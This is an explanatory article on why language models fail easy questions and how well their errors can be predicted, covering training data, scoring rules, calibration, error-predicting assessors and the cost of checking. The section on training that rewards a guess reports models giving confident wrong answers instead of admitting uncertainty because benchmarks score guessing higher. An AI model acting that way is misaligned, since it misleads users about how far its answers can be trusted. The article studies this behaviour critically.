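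The model failed because the solutions in its training data rarely started from a board that was already close to solved. Of the roughly 10.5 trillion possible boards, only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random training boards would probably contain none. The model had learned to continue solutions that start from a well-scrambled board, which is slightly different from learning to solve the puzzle from any board.

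This is the clearest demonstration of any of the causes, because Bhatia knew everything in the model's training data. Applying it to commercial chatbots requires inference. Their training data include plenty of easy questions, but people rarely write down what is obvious to everyone, so some simple tasks may be as rare there as nearly finished boards were in Bhatia's data. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix his model's failure, but a chatbot company can make the same kind of fix only for gaps it knows about.

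Multiplication is a more ordinary example. To work out 47 × 36, a person finds 47 × 6 = 282, keeps it in mind, finds 47 × 30 = 1,410 and adds the two to get 1,692. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research into why standard training often fails to teach models this process. Models learn patterns from examples, but any particular large multiplication is less likely to be among those examples, and solving it requires storing partial results for later use.

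### Training that rewards a guess

Lack of practice can explain why a model's answer is wrong, but not why the model gives that answer instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a two-part explanation, with one part for each main stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. They prove that this produces errors even if every training text is true, by comparing writing with judging. Take a collection of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. If m is the share of statements this sorts wrongly, then

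error rate of the model's own writing ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are off at the cut-off. When there are far more possible errors than valid statements and δ is small, a model that missorts 5% of statements will write errors at least about 10% of the time. Letter counting is one of their examples. A model that can't separate "DEEPSEEK has one D" from "DEEPSEEK has two Ds" will sometimes write the false one.

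Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most tests discourage it. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which beats 0 however small p is. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score becomes

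p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of an answer expects 0.6 points for giving it on an ordinary test, and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points with the penalty, so it should decline.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model can score better by guessing. The claim that this explains how models behave is an inference. Kalai and colleagues support it with theory and their benchmark survey, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. The results of Humanity's First Exam partly fit the idea, since models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong answers. But Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39%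 of their failed cases, against 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. All three companies face much the same public benchmarks, so their own training choices must matter too.

### Chance and slips

Random sampling turns a small probability of error into an actual error for some users, but the other causes determine how large that probability is. Chance can't explain most failures of the best models. When several models fail the same family of prompts, they tend to fail the same prompt in it. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Of the 108 attempts at that prompt, 78 failed, while the other three prompts together produced only 11 failures. Independent random errors would not be concentrated on one prompt like that, so something about it must make it hard for models in general.

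Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step of a procedure has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 20-step procedure will go wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). Malek and colleagues made tasks longer without making any single step harder, and accuracy generally fell. Some errors came from miscopying a formula from one line to the next.

In 42 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures, the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. This can happen because the model generates the final answer as it does any other text. Correct working makes the right answer much more probable but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a model asked to reverse DEEPSEEK could correctly list K, E, E, S, P, E, E, D and then write "KEEPSPEED", which looks more like English than "KEESPEED" does. (This example is invented, and Kelly and colleagues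 don't say what causes these slips.) Small, fast models produced 111 of the 132 slips, so larger models seem to make such slips much less often.

### What longer reasoning changes

Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per question in Humanity's First Exam at low reasoning effort and 6,616 at high effort. The table shows how whole-family scores changed for Carbon and four other models.

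| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic, low effort | Highest effort | Vision, low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |

Sonnet's large gain on pictures is unusual. Across all 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints, such as forbidden words, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects. Hydrogen did worse on pictures with more reasoning, though some of that drop could be chance because there were only 51 vision families.

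The same model answers the same questions at both settings, so this is an experiment, and it shows that many errors on text come from answering with too little working. Written working gives letters their own tokens and stores partial results where the model can use them. It can't add detail that the image encoder left out, which may be why pictures benefit less. That explanation is a guess, particularly for counting, where the probes suggest that the encoder often captures the information needed.

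Reasoning reduces the effect of familiarity on a model's accuracy but doesn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare task that earlier models did badly, with 99.9% accuracy. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

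Newer models are improving on picture questions much faster than the effect of longer reasoning would suggest. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the whole-family score on vision rose from 73.9% to 90.2%, and between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 it rose from 30.5% to 62.4%. All four models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not favour the newer ones. The companies haven't said which changes produced these gains. Progress is less even on reasoning and language questions, where both versions of Astra scored 88.9%, the equivalent of 16 families out of 18.

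## Can anyone tell in advance which answers will be wrong?

Nobody can reliably tell which easy questions a model will get wrong, though some warnings are better than guessing. A warning could come from how hard people find the question, how the model did on similar questions, how confident the model is, or a separate program trained to predict its mistakes. All of these are more informative about large groups of questions than about any single question.

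### Questions that people find hard

People naturally assume that models fail on the same questions people do. Researchers call the extent of this match "difficulty concordance". Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured it for 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023.

The researchers used five tasks: adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming information (for example, putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order). For each task, they found a measure of how hard a question is for people, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then put all the questions on one scale from 0 to 100, which gives the percentage of people who would fail, as estimated by people themselves. The anagram "efe" (fee) scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting)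 scores 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) scores 97.

Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so within each kind of task, human difficulty was a useful guide to where models would make mistakes. But almost no level was easy enough to be free of errors. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

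A model could also be safe to use if it declined questions that were too hard for it, but these models rarely did. As questions got harder, wrong answers became more common, but non-answers mostly did not. Training models to follow instructions made them more accurate, but it also replaced many of their non-answers with plausible wrong answers.

These models are now very old, and the study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, so its error rates don't apply to current ones. In the more recent Humanity's First Exam, models tended to do better on the skills that people did worse on. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 of their narrow skills by how well people did and by how well the 18 models did, and found a correlation of −0.64 between the two rankings. (A value of +1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 would mean exactly opposite ones.) People were least accurate on logical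 deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for the models.

The human scores cover all 315 candidate questions, but the model scores cover only the 136 that were kept, so only the order of the skills can be compared. Part of the reversal may also come from keeping only questions that at least one model had failed. Models are good at text puzzles, so a text puzzle that one fails is probably fiddly enough that some people fail it too, whereas a model can fail a fairly simple picture question. Across everything a person might ask, from primary school sums to research problems, models very likely still get harder questions wrong more often. The correlation suggests only that this pattern doesn't hold among questions that are all fairly easy.

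The number of people who solved a question was no better a guide to whether the models would. The models averaged 89% on the 86 original questions that all four people solved, and 93% on the 50 that only three solved. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86. This is a weak test, because four people are too few to distinguish a very easy question from a slightly harder one. If 90% of people can solve a question, all four will solve it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Still, the results don't support the idea that a model will reliably solve a question if everyone else does.

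People also made their own kinds of mistakes. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. On another, three of the four missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. Someone who predicts a model's errors from the ones they would make themselves will often check the wrong answers.

### Success on a similar question

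Another option, trying the model on a similar question first, helps only a little. Humanity's First Exam includes families of four similar prompts, and for the top 12 models, the correlation between results within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20. It would be 0 if failing one prompt didn't help predict the results on the others, and 1 if a model always passed or failed all four together.

A simple calculation shows what such a correlation is worth to a user. If a model fails a share q of prompts, and r is the correlation between two prompts A and B in the same family, then

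P(fails B, given that it failed A) = q + r(1 − q)

P(fails B, given that it passed A) = q(1 − r)

Suppose a model fails 5% of questions, and its failures on questions A and B have a correlation of 0.15. If it fails A, its chance of failing B rises from 5% to about 19%. If it passes A, the chance falls only to about 4%. Seeing the model fail is therefore a useful warning, although it will still probably get the next question right. But users of a good model will nearly always see it succeed, which is hardly any reassurance about the next answer.

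The researchers' reworded prompts were about as hard as the originals. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of the originals and 93.2% of the variants correctly in all four runs, and none of the top 12 models had a gap of more than 4.5 points. When a model failed something in a family of four prompts, it did worst on the original about a quarter of the time, as chance would predict.

### The model's own confidence

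A user can also ask the model how sure it is. How useful its stated confidence is depends on calibration and discrimination. Confidence calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the model is correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

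Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Y | 95% on the 80 right answers, 90% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Z | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For Y it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

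X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Y is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet a user who has noticed the pattern can catch all 20 errors by checking every answer with confidence below 95%. X and Y have almost the same Brier score, so a user can't tell from that score alone which problem a model has. Z is the most useful to someone who doesn't know how a model's confidence relates to its errors, since checking the 20 answers with low confidence will find 16 of the 20 errors.

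Rabanser and colleagues measured both properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 questions from a test called GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench. After each task, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So newer models' confidence ratings matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA the ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

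Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, shows the same pattern. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

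The customer-service results rest on only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 of the original 50 for errors such as wrong reference answers. Those errors make models look overconfident, because a model that is sure of a correct answer gets marked wrong. But with only 26 tasks left, a model may fail just five, and its AUROC then depends on those five failures. This problem grows as models improve.

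None of these items were quick questions with obvious answers, and the evidence on such questions is thinner. OpenAI's models rarely hedged when they failed in Humanity's First Exam, so a user who relied on expressions of doubt to spot errors would have missed nearly all of them. Anthropic's models hedged far more often when they failed, but Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so their results don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong or those models just write that way.

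Models' stated confidence is also an inconsistent and overoptimistic guide to correctness, according to Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Confidence*. They tested other kinds of self-rating with 12 models on 38 tasks and found that asking how much effort a task took gave less overoptimistic estimates. This may be because the question is about the task rather than whether the model is right, though that is a guess.

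A warning would be most useful before the model does any work, but models are poor at predicting how well they will do. *RPRA* (2026) tested whether models could predict the score that a judge would give their answer. The predictions varied widely in quality between datasets. Reasoning models often did better, and small models typically did no better than random guessing.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested what helps models make such forecasts by asking them to predict their own rates on various evaluations, some of which concerned misbehaviour rather than right answers. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.04 when the model had only an abstract description of the evaluation, 0.19 when it also had its own past results, and 0.24 when it had the exact questions. The paper attributes the improvement to the extra information, not to any special knowledge a model has of itself.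 If so, a user with a good record of a model's past errors should not expect to learn much more by asking the model.

Models also don't reliably learn about their own abilities from experience. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can accurately repeat performance figures they are given, but struggle to form a trustworthy view of their abilities from feedback on their own work. Even a self-assessment that looks accurate may not predict how the model will do on later tasks.

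### Programs that predict errors

Researchers can train a separate program, called an assessor, to estimate the chance that a model will answer a new question correctly. They give the model thousands of questions, record which answers are right, and train the assessor on those results.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested simple assessors that saw only the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. For each of 41 language models, it turned the questions into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of statistical classifier on the results, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. Most pairs did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7.

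Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how much work a user could safely hand over. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and an assessor picks out 40 questions on which the model gets 38 right. A user who accepts 5% errors can then delegate 40% of the questions, a share the researchers call the "predictably valid region". In their tests, this region was large when the user would accept 20% errors, unsurprisingly, since the best model was already right 75% of the time. It shrank sharply at 10% and 5%, and fell to almost nothing below 5%. It was also smaller when they tested the assessors on a different set of questions from the one used to train them.

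Better descriptions of the questions give better predictions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. Two of the scales cover difficulty that comes from how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. Ten simple sums in one question need no more mathematical ability than one sum, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake.

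GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and five people who checked a sample of the ratings largely agreed with them. The researchers then trained an assessor for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. They compared these assessors with two alternatives that worked from the question's text. The table gives the average AUROC for each approach, with more weight on the more accurate models.

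| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The text, turned into average word values | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings held up best on unfamiliar questions, which matters because users keep asking new ones. Predicting from the model's average accuracy alone would score 0.5 in every column, since it gives every question the same chance of success. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the prediction score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for o1, the strongest model in the study, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers think this is partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models.

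Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure closely matches the AUROC for those models on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), but AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct. Even a high share of correct predictions can mean little when a model rarely fails. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single attempts right in Humanity's First Exam, so a program that always predicted success would be 97.8% accurate without ever predicting an error.

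Rare errors are hard to catch even with a good AUROC. A model might give 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and have an assessor with an AUROC of 0.84. If the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, checking every answer below a cut-off that flags 10% of the right ones will catch about 110 of the 200 errors. It will also flag 980 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining answers will be about 1%, down from 2%. With an AUROC of 0.75, the same cut-off would catch only about 74 errors. Checking the flagged answers may be well worth doing, but many errors will remain, and the user will have no further sign of where they are.

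Easy items are probably the worst case for this method. An assessor that uses a question's demands will predict success when they are low, and "Add 3913 and 92" would score low on nearly every scale. The assessor could still learn that unusual questions are riskier, which might help with altered riddles. But the scales cover only text, and most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures. An assessor trained on easy picture questions might do better than these results suggest.

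### Errors that other people have already seen

Errors on easy questions have patterns. The type of question helps predict them, though less well for the best model than for a small, fast one. On whole families, the small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 44.8 points lower on questions with pictures than on text alone, while the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 8.0 points lower.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompt, and not only in the spatial reasoning family described earlier. In 122 of the 136 families, at least two of the 18 models failed at least one prompt. In 83 of those 122, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In families where three or more models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% that Kelly and colleagues would expect if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt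 in the family.

This is compatible with the weak correlation within families. A model's failure on one prompt helps little in predicting how it will do on a similar prompt, but it helps quite a lot in predicting how another model will do on the same prompt. Someone who has seen several models fail the exact question should expect the next one to have trouble with it too.

A company that tests models can run the same prompt many times on many models, compare the answers with a known correct one, and keep a list of the prompts that fail. Astra's mistakes in Humanity's First Exam were mostly on prompts it failed in all six runs, so someone with such a list could predict them almost completely. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out more generally that errors that look random can turn out to follow a pattern. When a model gets the same prompt right in some runs and wrong in others, even a perfect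 list could give only the odds of an error.

Ordinary users usually ask a question because they don't have the answer, and they haven't seen other models attempt it. They can know that a model is more likely to make a mistake counting objects in a picture than adding two numbers, but not which of two similar arrangements of mugs it will miscount. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly and did only slightly better than guessing.

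Predicting how many answers will be wrong is much easier than predicting which ones. A company that has a model count the objects in 10,000 photographs can have someone check a random 500 of the counts. If 10 of those are wrong, probably about 200 of the 10,000 are, give or take a hundred or so. That estimate may be enough to decide whether the model is good enough for the job, but the company still won't know which of the unchecked counts are wrong.

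## Why do unpredictable errors cost more than the error rate suggests?

Errors are less of a problem when users know where to expect them, because users can check the risky answers and accept the rest. If any answer could be wrong, users have to check everything or put up with the errors.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each count the objects in 1,000 photographs, and each gets 50 counts wrong. One makes mistakes only on the 100 photographs taken at night, where it gets half the counts wrong. The other can make a mistake on any photograph. Suppose also that checking a count takes one minute and always finds the error if there is one, while a missed error wastes 15 minutes.

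Let p be the probability that a count is wrong, L the loss from a missed error and c the cost of a check. Leaving a count unchecked costs p × L on average, and checking it costs c, so a check pays when

p × L > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c/L. Here c/L is 1/15, or about 6.7%.

For the system that fails only at night, each night photograph has an expected loss of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, which is more than the cost of a check, 1. The best policy is to check all 100 night photographs and none of the other 900, for a total cost of 100. For the system that can fail anywhere, every photograph has an expected loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which is less than the cost of a check. The best policy is then to check nothing and accept 50 errors, for a total cost of 750.

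If a missed error costs 30, the expected loss per photograph rises to 1.5 for the system that can fail anywhere. Checking every count is then worthwhile and costs 1,000. The system that fails only at night still costs 100.

| Loss from a missed error | Errors only at night | Errors anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 (checking makes no difference) | 100 (check nothing) |
| 15 | 100 (check the night photographs) | 750 (check nothing) |
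| 30 | 100 (check the night photographs) | 1,000 (check everything) |

If a person can count the objects for the same cost of 1 per photograph and each error causes a loss of 30, the system that fails only at night saves 90% of the work, while the equally accurate system that can fail anywhere saves none.

Factories have long used the same rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, which advises companies to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a defect, and to inspect none otherwise. In one of his examples, a television maker tested every circuit for $0.30, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to fix later. Testing made sense only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty, but only 0.015% were. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a mistake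 cost $500 to correct, so an error rate of 0.1% justified checking every transaction. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything, but Papadakis, a quality engineer, described several factories where full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

Deming's rule depends on a stable defect rate, so even a company that inspects "none" has to sample enough parts to know that the rate hasn't changed. It is harder to know this about a chatbot's error rate, because the maker can update the chatbot at any time.

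Imperfect warnings are useful too. In the earlier example, an assessor flagged 1,090 of a model's 10,000 answers and caught about 110 of its 200 errors. If a missed error costs 15 and a check costs 1, the best policy without the assessor is to check nothing, which costs 3,000. Checking only the flagged answers costs 1,090, and the 90 remaining errors cost 1,350, for a total of 2,440, almost a fifth less. If users knew exactly which answers were wrong, they would check only those 200, at a total cost of 200.

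### Learning where a system fails

Users of the system that fails only at night can work around its errors only if they notice the pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how simple and consistent an error pattern has to be for people to learn it. Online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Players who accepted Marvin's judgement gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin went wrong.

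If Marvin has a probability p of being wrong, accepting its judgement earns 4(1 − p) − 16p = 4 − 20p cents on average. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice when p is above 20%.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds and several heavily penalised mistakes realised that colour didn't matter. Players scored lower when the pattern had two parts, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

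Consistency mattered even more. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the risky objects but never about the others, players' decisions still improved over time, though they found the pattern harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the risky objects and 15% of the others, the share of correct decisions stayed near 50% throughout. The best strategy had not changed, since 15% is still below the 20% error rate at which the button is worth using. A player who followed this strategy would have been right in about 85% of rounds, but hardly anyone seems to have found it.

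The experiment had only 25 workers per condition, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That probably makes the workers look better at learning than they were. The objects also had only a few features, while written questions can differ in far more ways. Language models resemble the hardest version of the game, because some kinds of question are riskier than others but few are completely safe. Chatbot users have months to learn instead of one session, but an update can make what they have learned out of date. In earlier work, the same group found that a more accurate version of a system can make people's decisions worse if it fails where they had learned to trust the old one.

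### Choosing tasks from a few answers

People who don't know a model's error pattern still have to decide what to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, start from the idea that people see a few answers and generalise from them. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in practice people choose the questions, and their choice depends on the model. Performance in use is therefore

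Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where the sum covers all questions x, f is the model, t is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h is the share of its work that question x makes up. A better model gets more questions right, which raises t. It can also change h, by making people confident enough to ask questions that it can't answer.

Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users soon learn to ask the weaker model only about arithmetic. When they see the stronger one solve multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all the mathematics that comes before. Suppose they ask the weaker model 100 arithmetic questions, and the stronger model those same questions plus 100 on each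 kind of calculus. The weaker model gets all 100 right, and the stronger one gets 200 out of 300 right. The stronger model's error rate in use is therefore 33%, even though it does at least as well as the weaker model on every question.

The stronger model also gives 100 more correct answers, so its users aren't necessarily worse off. If a correct answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −L, the weaker model's answers are worth 100 in total and the stronger model's are worth 200 − 100L. The stronger model is therefore worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

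Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

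The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these changes, and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight larger models. For users who would rely on a model if they were at least 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best match, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who needed to be 99% confident because mistakes would be very harmful, GPT-4 had the worst match (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

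The evidence for that reversal is rather weak. At the 99% threshold, the score mostly measures how doubtful people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4 only slightly higher. The researchers sampled 500 question pairs, so some of the difference could be chance. They also estimated people's beliefs after a single answer, and did not observe anyone deciding what to delegate. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in practice, but the survey doesn't establish how often that happens.

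There seems to be no direct replication with newer models. The closest later experiment is by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In it, 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. People carried some of their confidence from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Within a task, they changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. For example, someone whose confidence should have dropped from 80% to 60% would have stopped at about 70%. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy then largely determined whether they used its answers.

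It is reasonable to carry some trust over from one task to another, because a system that does one task well is more likely to do another well. But a user who comes to trust a chatbot because it corrects grammar well can then lose money when it misreads a diagram.

### Benchmarks and the tasks people have

Organisations often choose a model by its benchmark score, which can mislead them in a different way. Gans illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the spans between them are tasks where it has to work out an answer from what it knows about nearby tasks. Longer spans are more dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average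 of 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the 5-metre figure that the bridge is safe.

In general,

experienced average = ordinary average × (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their average. For the bridge, CV is 3/5 = 0.6, and 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. In Gans's model, the average squared error within a span is proportional to its length, so a benchmark that gives every span equal weight understates the error by the same factor. If the pylons stand at random places, CV is 1 and users face twice the error that the benchmark shows. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres but leaves the factor at 1.36. A better model would thus make fewer errors while its benchmark score remained just as misleading in proportion.

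Gans also calculates the value of knowing where the long spans are. He sets the value of an error-free answer at 1 and subtracts a loss that grows with the error. Under his formula, at the point where a user who trusts every answer just breaks even, one who can see each answer's risk gets about a third of the value of an error-free system, because they can avoid the bad answers. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. Below the break-even point, users who can't see the risks are better off not using the model, and small improvements don't benefit them.

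The doubling depends on the pylons standing at random and the benchmark sampling one task per span. Humanity's First Exam probably overstates errors in use, since it includes only questions that models have failed. More generally, according to a related working paper, Gans's *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an organisation loses more in use than the benchmark suggests exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks that the system handles worst.

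Suppose a model gets 1% of text questions and 9% of picture questions wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of each will show an error rate of 5%, but a company whose questions are 90% pictures will see an error rate of 8.2%, and one whose questions are 90% text will see 1.8%. Gans therefore wants AI companies to publish scores for each category of task, so that customers can weight them by their own use. Customers could then estimate their own error rates, but the first company still wouldn't know which of its pictures the model will misread.

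### Long tasks

Small error rates grow quickly when a task has many steps. A 1% chance of error per step, which spoils about 18% of 20-step procedures, leaves only 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰), provided the steps are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

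H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is now the accuracy of a single step. At 99% accuracy, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it can manage about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a benchmark, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested models by giving them a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word at a time and asking for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the small open models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy also fell as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more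 mistakes afterwards, which suggests that errors lead to further errors. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, and in 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Current models may well manage more.

The success rate depends heavily on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. A model that gets every step wrong in 1% of its tasks and every step right in the rest also has 99% accuracy per step, but it succeeds at 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. But a step that a model consistently gets wrong will ruin every task that contains it, and *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, points out that a majority vote over several attempts doesn't help.

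Long tasks also increase both the work of checking and the loss from a missed error. If any of 100 steps could be wrong, someone may have to check all 100. If they miss a mistake at step 5, they may also have to throw away the 95 steps after it.

### Proving that errors are rare

One way to avoid checking is to show that a system almost never fails, but this takes a lot of testing. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

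(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%.

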